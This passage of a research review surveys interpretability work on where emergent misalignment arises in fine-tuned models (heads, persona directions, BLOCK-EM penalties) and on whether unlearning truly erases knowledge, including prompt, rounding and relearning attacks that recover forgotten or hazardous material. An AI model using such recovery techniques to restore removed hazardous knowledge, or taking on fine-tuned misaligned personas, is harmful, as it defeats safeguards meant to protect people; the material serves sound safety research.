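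Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched for attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they subtracted its average activations on good answers from those on bad answers to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the residual stream along that direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure for all three models.

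Finally, as each fine-tuned model wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model, which processed the same text alongside it. For comparison, they did the same with five random heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated misaligned but coherent.

| Fine-tuned on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
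|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so general damage can't explain the drop. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effect in the financial and sports models is too large to be sampling error. These outputs are necessary for much of the misaligned behaviour.

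However, the experiment changed only activations, and this fine-tuning had altered the MLPs as well as attention. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible. An experimenter could test the heads' own weights by rewinding just those five heads in the fine-tuned model. If the misalignment remained, the heads were only passing on a signal from elsewhere, as the middle-layer heads in Sun and colleagues' study of instructions seemed to do. The search also didn't cover MLPs, so it would have missed any that were involved.

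The heads' outputs have a weaker causal effect. Copying the outputs of all five heads into the base model closed only about a fifth of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, and about half for the other two. This measures a change in an internal signal, and the paper doesn't report whether the base model then gave any misaligned answers.

### Moving a "persona" between models

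Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether a direction in a model's activations can produce misaligned behaviour. They worked with Qwen2.5-32B and computed the direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They call it a persona because earlier work had linked similar directions to a kind of character that the model adopts. Their "transplant" adds the direction to the activations of a second model, without moving any weights. The two models share only their original pretraining.

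This made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. The effect was small but appeared across all eight test questions. On 20 further questions not used to compute the direction, the rate was 6.3%, against 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added. Removing the direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice cut the rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing random directions left it near 22%.

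Neither result holds in every case. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to the ordinary instruction-tuned model, none of its 800 answers was misaligned. A direction they built in that model by a different procedure raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5% at the same strength. A direction, like transplanted weights, can therefore produce a behaviour in one model and fail to produce it in another.

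The persona direction looked even less like a simple cause of misalignment during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on the bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona. The misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from 24% to 50%, though it should have fallen if the persona were the only route to misalignment. Pushing in random directions caused no increase. The rise may have occurred because training compensated for the push by changing the weights more strongly in the opposite direction.

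How much misalignment appears also depends on which weight changes the training method allows. Training on the same insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers with small LoRA adapters and 0.3% when all the weights were trained. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with enough freedom to change learns to write bad code as a separate skill, while a restricted model can more easily strengthen a persona it already has. Freezing experiments had the same difficulty, since the location of a skill depended on what the experimenter let training change.

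They also compared the persona with a refusal direction. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on secure code moved it further along this direction than fine-tuning on insecure code did, but only the insecure code made it broadly misaligned. Refusal and emergent misalignment therefore seem to be largely separate inside the model, which fits the behaviour Rao and colleagues observed.

### Blocking one route

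Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop misalignment from forming. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they selected 20 features at layer 20. Increasing or decreasing one of these could make the original model misaligned, and the opposite change could make a misaligned model behave better.

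They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with a penalty added to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in an untouched copy on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This form applies to features that rise with misalignment, and the two activities swap places for features that fall. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature's activity in the direction associated with misalignment.

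After one pass through the training data, 40% of answers were misaligned without a penalty on the chosen features and 2.8% with a very strong one, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. A weaker penalty removed an average of 93% of the misalignment across six kinds of training data, with little loss of coherence. The models still learned the bad advice they were being trained to give. Penalizing random features instead didn't work.

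When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the training, the misalignment gradually came back. The penalty applies to activations at layer 20, so the later layers might have learned to get around it. To test this, they froze the weights of layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, but the misalignment still came back. The layers up to 20 can therefore learn the behaviour by themselves, even with the penalty in place.

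A new search at layer 20 then found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. The original 20 features were evidently the easiest way to produce misalignment, but not the only way. After only one search, an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that misalignment requires those features.

### How stable the phenomenon is

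All of this assumes that emergent misalignment is stable enough to have a location. Rao and colleagues doubt that it is as robust as earlier papers suggested. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the misalignment seemed to disappear after 40 examples of good advice and not to return during the second round of risky advice.

The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did make the model misaligned again, so the apparent lasting cure had depended largely on length. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds showed only irregular swings.

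Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect themselves, and their main tests used only one model and one kind of advice. But if answer length can influence the result this much, a direction or head that seems to control misalignment might partly control length or style. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their own direction may include differences in length or style. Comparing misaligned answers only with aligned ones of the same length and tone would reduce this risk.

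### Values or a switch for behaviour

The persona experiment is the clearest sign that these interventions switch existing behaviour on or off. Drake and Eberstadt added the same direction for every question, so it can't contain the harmful answers on each topic. The model must already have been able to write those answers, and the added direction made it more likely to do so. They also detected the persona in the base model, before any instruction training. The ability to give hostile or reckless advice was presumably there from pretraining, and none of these experiments tried to locate it.

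Refusal also seems to work like a switch. Li and Kim describe safety training as teaching a model to choose between a safe and an unsafe direction for its reasoning. The transplanted MLPs contain billions of weights and could hold much more than a switch, but Zong and colleagues measured only whether the hybrid refused. A model that refuses because a request is dangerous and one that refuses because it contains alarming words would score the same on most harmful requests. The 33 mistaken refusals suggest that at least some of the transplanted behaviour was a reaction to alarming words.

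A component that encoded a value should affect many behaviours in ways that fit a single preference. An aversion to harming people, for example, should make a model refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, and give careful medical advice even when nobody mentions safety. Nobody has yet transplanted a set of weights into another model and tested the resulting model on all three behaviours together. A component that passed this test could still be a very general switch rather than a value, but one that failed would be unlikely to be either.

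## Restoring original parts to check whether unlearning erased anything

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself and keep everything else. Most methods fine-tune the model on a forget set, the material it should lose. Many also use a retain set, material on which it should perform as before. If the unlearned model fails questions about the forget set, either its weights no longer contain the answers or it has stopped retrieving them.

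To help tell these apart, an experimenter can put parts from a saved copy of the original model back into the unlearned one and check whether the lost answers return. If restoring one component's weights brings them back, the rest of the unlearned model still holds everything else needed to produce them. If that component only helps with retrieval, unlearning must have left the knowledge in place.

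### Value vectors and coefficients

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment, using Geva and colleagues' view of the MLP as a memory. For an input $x$, the MLP adds to the residual stream

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron $i$ has incoming weights $k_i$, called its key, and outgoing weights $v_i$, called its value vector. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on how well the input matches the key, and $f$ is the non-linear function. In Llama models, the gate and up matrices together compute the coefficients, and the down matrix contains the value vectors.

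On this view, a value vector holds knowledge as the tokens it makes more likely, and its coefficient sets how much of the vector is added to the stream. For example, if a value vector adds 2 points to the score of "Hogwarts" for each unit of its coefficient, it adds 6 points when the coefficient is 3 and nothing when the coefficient is 0. Unlearning could therefore suppress a fact by changing the value vector or by lowering the coefficient. The value vectors are weights, but the coefficients are activations that depend on everything earlier layers wrote to the stream.

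### What each restoration recovered

Hong and colleagues used two models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 Chat and OLMo, and ten well-known concepts for each. To make the models forget these concepts, they trained them on texts from OLMo's pretraining data and from a public replica of Llama's. One method, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer a different answer over the original one.

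They then restored the coefficients, the value vectors or the attention outputs in the unlearned models, five neighbouring layers at a time. For ten questions per concept and 30 generated tokens per question, they calculated a Knowledge Recovery Score:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L^{\text{restored}},\, L^{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(L^{\text{unlearned}},\, L^{\text{original}})}$$

Here $L$ is the list of scores a model gives to all possible next tokens, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two such lists, averaged over questions and tokens. A KRS of 0 means the restoration brought the unlearned model no closer to the original, and 1 means the restored model gives the same scores as the original.

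| Restored from the original model | Restored as | Knowledge Recovery Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Weights | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Activations | Above 0.3 or 0.4 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | Activations | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Activations | Above 0.9 at best |

Restoring attention also changes the input to later MLPs, and so changes their coefficients. In a stricter version of the experiment that isolated each part, Hong and colleagues found that restoring attention contributed to the coefficients of the last MLPs.

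Hong and colleagues infer that unlearning changed how the models retrieve the knowledge, mainly through the coefficients of the last MLPs, and left the knowledge in the value vectors almost untouched. They expected a change to retrieval to affect other knowledge too, so they tested four unlearning methods on unrelated questions. As the answers about the target concepts moved further from the originals during training, so did the answers to the unrelated questions. This fits their explanation, but removing knowledge that many answers depend on could have the same effect.

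### Why the value vectors recovered nothing

The lowest score in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. If unlearning has reduced a neuron's coefficient to 0, restoring its value vector changes nothing, because the MLP multiplies that vector by 0. The score would then be close to zero even if unlearning had erased the vector. Restoring only five layers at a time could also miss a loss spread over many more layers.

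The highest score is better evidence that the value vectors remained largely intact. In that test, combining the original coefficients with the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output, so unlearning can't have changed those vectors much, at least in the layers where the restoration worked.

KRS measures how closely the output resembles the original model's, not how many answers are correct. A KRS of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the squared difference, so the typical difference in a token's score is still about 45% of its size before the restoration. Unlearning can also change a model's style or make it refuse, and undoing those changes would raise the KRS without recovering any facts. Counting correct answers before and after the restoration would show how much of the KRS reflects knowledge.

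### Recovery or import

Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors as weights, but they restored the coefficients and attention outputs as activations from the original model, which could still produce the answer. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, so restoring the coefficients of three layers inserts about 33,000 numbers per token, which may carry the answer into the unlearned model.

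Restoring the coefficient of a late value vector for "Hogwarts" would make the model write the word even if unlearning had erased the link between Harry Potter's school and its name from the earlier layers. The Nobel example had the same problem, because the patched neuron's output included what an earlier head had computed.

As a control, an experimenter can make the same restoration in a model that never learned the facts. If that model also gives the right answers, the restored activations supplied them. If only the unlearned model does, it must have kept something that the other model lacks. An experimenter could also restore the original keys and attention matrices as weights and let the unlearned model compute its own coefficients. That would avoid importing activations, but the restored weights might contain part of the knowledge, so this test needs the same control.

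For famous concepts, the control would require pretraining a large model on data that never mentions them. Using invented facts takes much less compute, because the control only needs fine-tuning. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and a control model on all except the forget set, which contains the ones to be unlearned.

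Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, did this with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. They ran the model that had never seen the forget set on questions from it, and replaced its residual stream at one layer, at the last position only, with the stream from the fully trained model. Its accuracy on the next token of the answer rose from 0.61 to 1.00. (It could already predict many tokens because it saw the correct answer up to that point.)

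A single vector can therefore carry an answer into a model that never learned it. Kim and colleagues found that the replacement worked even from intermediate layers, at a depth that varied widely from one token to the next. This is more surprising than success near the top of the network, where almost none of the recipient is left to run. Because Kim and colleagues replaced the whole stream rather than the coefficients, their result doesn't prove that Hong and colleagues' high scores came from answers carried over in this way. But that remains possible, so the scores don't establish that the unlearned models still held the knowledge.

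### Patching the unlearned model's states into the original

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) avoids the problem by reversing the direction, inserting the unlearned model's residual stream into the fully trained model. If the trained model can still recover the answer from it, that information must have come from the unlearned model.

The trained model knows the facts, so its later layers might supply an answer that the inserted stream lacks. To allow for this, Lee, Kim and Jo also inserted the stream from a model trained without the forget set. For each question, their Unlearning Depth Score is

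$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{U}}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{R}}$$

where $\Delta_l^{U}$ is how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the stream at layer $l$ comes from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_l^{R}$ is the fall when it comes from the model trained without the facts. They count only layers where $\Delta_l^{R}$ exceeds 0.05, and limit each $\Delta_l^{U}$ to between 0 and $\Delta_l^{R}$. If the two falls are 0.25 and 1.0 at every layer, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model's states are no more useful than those of a model that never had it. As a check, a model trained on half of the forget set scored 0.50.

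They tested 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, made with eight methods. The best-performing version made with gradient difference scored 0.52, and the best made with a form of DPO that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" scored 0.69. The best made with plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored only 0.25. The first two methods resemble those Hong and colleagues tested, and their scores don't fit the idea that such methods leave the knowledge almost untouched.

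The two sets of results may still be compatible. A 1-billion-weight model that learned about invented authors in a short fine-tuning run may lose that knowledge more easily than a 7-billion-weight model loses a concept it met throughout pretraining. A score may also be high either because unlearning erased the fact or because it distorted the residual stream so much that the trained model can't read it. Low scores are easier to interpret, because the trained model can use the information only if it is present.

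Averages can also hide large differences between types of question. In one model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while every other type, such as questions asking for names or book titles, scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so for names the training changes only the output.

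### Recovery through the prompt

Other evidence comes from changing only the prompt, which requires no activations or weights from the original model. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) deleted each word of a question in turn to find which ones the original model relied on for its answer. They then asked the unlearned model the same question with an added instruction to focus on some of those words. In one example, the model recovered the right answer when told to focus on "How" and "Northern".

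Across six unlearning methods, this recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31% about the Harry Potter books, and 54% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Sampling several answers from the unlearned model without the added instruction recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

This method still depends on the original model to determine which words to emphasize. The experimenters also tried different subsets of those words, and each attempt was another chance to get the right answer by luck, especially on a multiple-choice test. The result for the books is more convincing because those answers are harder to guess. Running the same search on a model that had never been trained on the books would show how much luck contributes. But a few words repeated from the question contain far less information than thousands of activations, so at least some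 of these answers were probably still in the weights.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes heavily unlearned models in which rephrased questions, examples in the prompt and rounding the weights recovered nothing, but retraining brought the knowledge back. A model may therefore still hold knowledge that prompts cannot recover, though retraining can also teach a fact afresh. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in networks trained on logical formulas, where an erased clause could return after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses.

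### What unlearning changes in the weights

Several 2026 studies compare models before and after unlearning, and most find small changes concentrated in the later layers. In the model that *QUAIL* (2026) examines, 83% of the weights were identical after unlearning, and the average change was 0.00003. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the changes to attention weights grow with depth, and *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) finds the largest updates in layers 24 to 31 of models that process both text and images. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the residual stream, which stayed almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply.

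This is what we would expect if unlearning mainly changed how late layers use knowledge that earlier layers still supply. It isn't proof, because the resetting experiments showed that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect, and because differences in the residual stream tend to build up with depth, wherever they begin.

Rounding the weights can undo unlearning if the changes are small enough. Developers often round weights to save memory, and a slightly altered weight may round to the same value as before. Rounding doesn't use the original model, so it can't bring in knowledge from it. *QUAIL* reports that, after rounding to 4 bits, at least 99.9% of the unlearned model's weights matched the original's, rounded the same way. But the rounding steps were 0.27 wide, much larger than most weights in a language model, so even two quite different versions of the model might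 match almost as well. At 8 bits, with steps of 0.017, 99% still matched. Neither figure measures how many forgotten answers return.

Some methods make larger changes. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method, REPO, with DPO and a related method on removing toxic language. All three changed later layers more than earlier ones, but REPO changed the weights much more, particularly from the middle of the network onwards. It was also much more resistant to retraining intended to bring the toxic behaviour back.

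## Whether knowing the location makes unlearning work

If researchers knew which weights held a piece of knowledge, they could change only those weights, which should remove the knowledge and preserve the model's other abilities. Localized unlearning methods try to do this. They score parts of the network by how much each seems to matter for the forget set, then train only the parts with the highest scores.

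*SIMU*, by Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), is a typical example. They scaled each MLP neuron's activation up from zero in small steps, measured how strongly the answers to be forgotten depended on it, and marked the highest-scoring neurons in each layer as critical. Then they applied gradient difference, changing only the attention weights and the critical neurons. On the TOFU benchmark, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights still answered 78% of the retain-set questions, compared with 72% when unlearning could change every neuron.

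However, the restricted model still answered 20% of the forget-set questions, compared with 10% for the unrestricted one, so some of its better retention may come from weaker unlearning. The main results don't include a run with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and they measure forgetting only by the model's outputs.

### Resetting the last layers

The most direct way to use a known location is to reset it. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) returned the last $k$ layers of image classifiers to an untrained state, froze the layers below, and retrained the reset layers on the retain set. They chose the last layers because early ones tend to detect generic patterns, while later ones specialize in the particular dataset.

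The method seemed to work at first. Goel and colleagues tried to make a 20-layer network forget one of five classes of photograph. The original network classified 98% of that class's training images correctly. This fell to 9.6% after they reset and retrained the last layer, and to 2.0% when they did the same with the last ten layers. Accuracy was about the same as for a network trained from scratch without the class, although resetting ten layers saved only about an eighth of the time.

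But forgetting a whole class is an easy test of unlearning, because the last layer has a separate output for each class. Retraining that layer without any images of one class trains the network never to predict that class, even if the earlier layers still contain information about it.

Goel and colleagues therefore designed a harder test. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in the training data, trained a 110-layer network, and then tried to make it forget the mislabeled images. After they reset and retrained the last layer, the network still confused cats with dogs, even in new photographs, much more than a network that had never trained on the mislabeled images. The confusion decreased gradually as they reset 10 and then 50 layers.

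The frozen layers may hold enough information to restore what the reset removed, as in Maini and colleagues' retraining tests. Resetting more layers helps, but the compute required approaches that of training from scratch.

Some of the remaining confusion may come from missing features rather than stored wrong labels. With half the labels swapped, the original network had no consistent way to tell cats from dogs, so its lower layers may never have learned the features that separate them. Goel and colleagues argue that unlearning sometimes requires a network to learn something new, which frozen layers cannot do.

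### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

The usual way to locate a fact in a language model has been causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers at one word and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

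ROME, a popular method for changing a single fact, relies on such results. It rewrites part of one MLP's down matrix. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, it edits layer 6 by default because tracing showed large average effects in the early layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this reasoning fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where tracing locates it.

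Tracing results did not predict how well edits to GPT-J would work. Across 652 facts that the model knew, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues combined the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

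These figures slightly exaggerate the failure, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But the result also held for editing methods whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on several versions of the problem, including one where the goal was to erase a fact by making the right answer less likely. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

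They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute. They also point out that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, not where to intervene. The experiments are therefore evidence against using causal tracing to guide editing, but a method that found the right weights might still help.

### Unlearning in the right weights and in random ones

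To test that possibility, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built models in which they knew the right weights. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first compares three existing localization methods with choosing weights at random. Each method picked 10% of the MLP value vectors in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and an OLMo model with 7 billion, and unlearning could change only those vectors.

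A fair comparison has to account for the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions, measured both for each blend, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the model retains more for the same amount of forgetting. Random vectors scored 0.529 in Llama and 0.582 in OLMo, and none of the three localization methods scored higher in either model.

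The methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues removed that doubt with a second experiment:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU retain set, using all its weights.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, so these target vectors held everything the model learned from it.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either the target vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors.

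The table gives the area under the curve for each of four unlearning methods, averaged over five repetitions.

| Unlearning method | Llama, target vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, target vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

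Knowing the location made no detectable difference. The two averages never differed by more than 0.007, and the wrong vectors sometimes did better. A smaller experiment on invented personal records had the same outcome.

The wrong vectors can do the job because an MLP adds up its value vectors, each weighted by its coefficient $m_i$. If learning the forget set changed each target vector by $\Delta_t$, then changes $\delta_r$ to other vectors cancel the effect on a given input whenever

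$$\sum_{r} m_r\,\delta_r = -\sum_{t} m_t\,\Delta_t$$

With thousands of vectors to adjust, many different changes can nearly satisfy this condition for the forget-set questions. Lee and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained each MLP to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned the forget set. Changing the other vectors worked about as well as changing the target vectors.

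However, when unlearning changed only the other vectors, the target vectors kept exactly the values they had after learning the facts, so undoing those changes would restore all the knowledge. This unlearning scored as well as unlearning in the right place, even though it did not erase what the target vectors had stored. The experiment measures how well unlearning can suppress knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities, and the location doesn't seem to matter for that.

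Unlearning in the right place may not erase the knowledge either. In the two-weight network, suppose training changed only $a$, which ended at 1.2, and the threshold is 1.0. Lowering either $a$ or $b$ by 0.3 makes the network fail, but it leaves the sum at 0.9, so retraining has to add only 0.1. An unlearning method that adjusts weights until the answers are wrong can stop there, even if it is adjusting the right weight.

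Resetting $a$ to 0 would remove everything. Similarly, restoring the target vectors to their values from before the second step would produce exactly the model that had never seen the forget set. Knowing the location is therefore very useful to someone who also has the old weights, but for an ordinary pretrained model, there is usually no saved checkpoint that lacks only the unwanted knowledge.

### Testing unlearning by retraining

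Relearning tests can detect knowledge that output tests miss, but what they show depends on the data used for retraining.

The simplest relearning test retrains the unlearned model on the forget set and counts the steps until it performs as well as it did before unlearning. Goel and colleagues warn that these counts are hard to compare between methods because they depend on the learning rate and on the performance level chosen to count as recovery. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) includes the necessary comparison with a model that never learned the material. A model unlearned with RMU, which pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction, reached the original level within 50 steps, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. The unlearned model had evidently kept something that made relearning faster.

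*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* uses a stricter version, which retrains the model on half of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other half. This works only if the facts are independent. If all the forgotten facts are about basketball players, a model can learn from half of them to answer "basketball" for the rest.

A third version trains only on the retain set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even this harmless training can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge. Earlier work had proposed moving the model further from its original weights to prevent this. The paper argues that total distance can't distinguish selective unlearning from random damage. It also argues that resistance to relearning depends partly on whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set. If so,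 location matters for relearning even though it made no difference in Lee and colleagues' output tests.

Location may mean directions in the model's activations rather than a set of individual weights, though. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variation, that retraining easily reverses these changes, and that changes to directions with less variation last longer.

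### Changing the layers that look facts up

The best evidence that location matters in ordinary pretrained models comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. First, some MLPs look up the fact and add it to the residual stream at the subject's name. Later components then extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the final output, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the extraction stage. Disabling extraction would leave the fact in the residual stream, and the model might still use it to answer another kind of question.

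Guo and colleagues worked with two Gemma models and a Llama model of 7 to 9 billion weights, and with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers improved sharply, which were between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in the others. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer after the researchers tried to make them forget every basketball player.

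| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

The multiple-choice questions show that the knowledge was still there after changing the components chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, although the results on the original prompt look like complete success. Changing the lookup MLPs worked on both and had the least effect on a test of general knowledge. Changing random components worked badly even on the original prompt, unlike using Lee and colleagues' random vectors, but Guo and colleagues used a learning rate tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited the random components.

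In a related experiment, the researchers edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of these athletes. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge about the other half when the edit had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when it had targeted the lookup MLPs. Consistent with this, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from early-layer activations in the models whose edited components were chosen by causal tracing.

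This is clear evidence against causal tracing, but the evidence for the lookup layers is weaker. In the full relearning results, training all the weights, all the MLPs or a random selection was competitive with training the lookup MLPs. The advantage also appeared on only one task. When the edit covered every athlete in one sport, all the models relearned completely, because the facts weren't independent. On CounterFact, a more varied collection of facts, no model recovered more than 7%, wherever the edit had been made.

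The edits taught the models wrong sports, so a low retraining score can mean either that a model lost the old fact or that it learned the wrong one very firmly. The multiple-choice results are therefore the best reason to target the lookup layers, because editing those layers did better on that test than every alternative.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer the location when they tested relearning, and Lee and colleagues, who knew the location, didn't test relearning. *LACUNA*, which Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues released in July 2026, combines a known location with a retraining test. It consists of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, trained to store the personal details of invented people in weights chosen beforehand.

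Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but for text about one of the people, they masked the gradients so that only the weights of that person's group changed. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorized too little to be useful.

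The people to forget come from three of the groups and the people to retain come from the other three, so the two sets of personal data are stored in different weights. The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, with 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each type of data.

To score a method, Boglioni and colleagues compare how much it changed the weights that learned the forget set and how much it changed the others. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the first group shows more sign of targeted change than one from the second:

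$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}\big)$$

with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the method can't tell the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. There are several ways to define the sign of change $s$, such as the size of the change or how far it reverses what the weight learned, and each method gets its best result among them.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the forgotten answers less likely. AlphaEdit edits MLPs in layers that earlier causal tracing work had suggested, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. A fourth method, OracleGrad, applies gradient difference only to the weights known to have learned the forget set. The table shows the results for email addresses. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens that the smaller model still got right.

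| Method | Location score (1B) | Forget set (1B) | Retain set (1B) | Change in general knowledge score (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 points |

Of the three existing methods, SimNPO caused the most forgetting, but it barely favoured the right weights. In the larger model, it also severely damaged general knowledge. The other kinds of data gave almost the same scores, at most 0.516 for the existing methods and at least 0.910 for OracleGrad.

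OracleGrad was bound to score high because it can't change any other weights, so the useful finding is how much each method leaked after retraining. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about different people, then prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person and counted how many people's details leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. The retraining data contained none of the forgotten details, so most of what leaked was presumably still in the weights. Some addresses may have been guessed from the person's name, but every method had the same chance of that.

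The pattern didn't hold for the numerical data. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, although it had hardly targeted the right weights. The 7-billion-weight model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, which had a location score of 0.500. A method therefore doesn't have to change the right weights to withstand this attack.

The attack is also fairly mild. It repeats the models' original instruction tuning, which trains small adapters in only the last two layers. That could restore access to knowledge in earlier layers, but it can't repair damage there. The larger model leaked less than the smaller one throughout, and Boglioni and colleagues say they can't tell whether it forgot more or the attack was too simple for a model of that size. Retraining all the weights would be a harder test.

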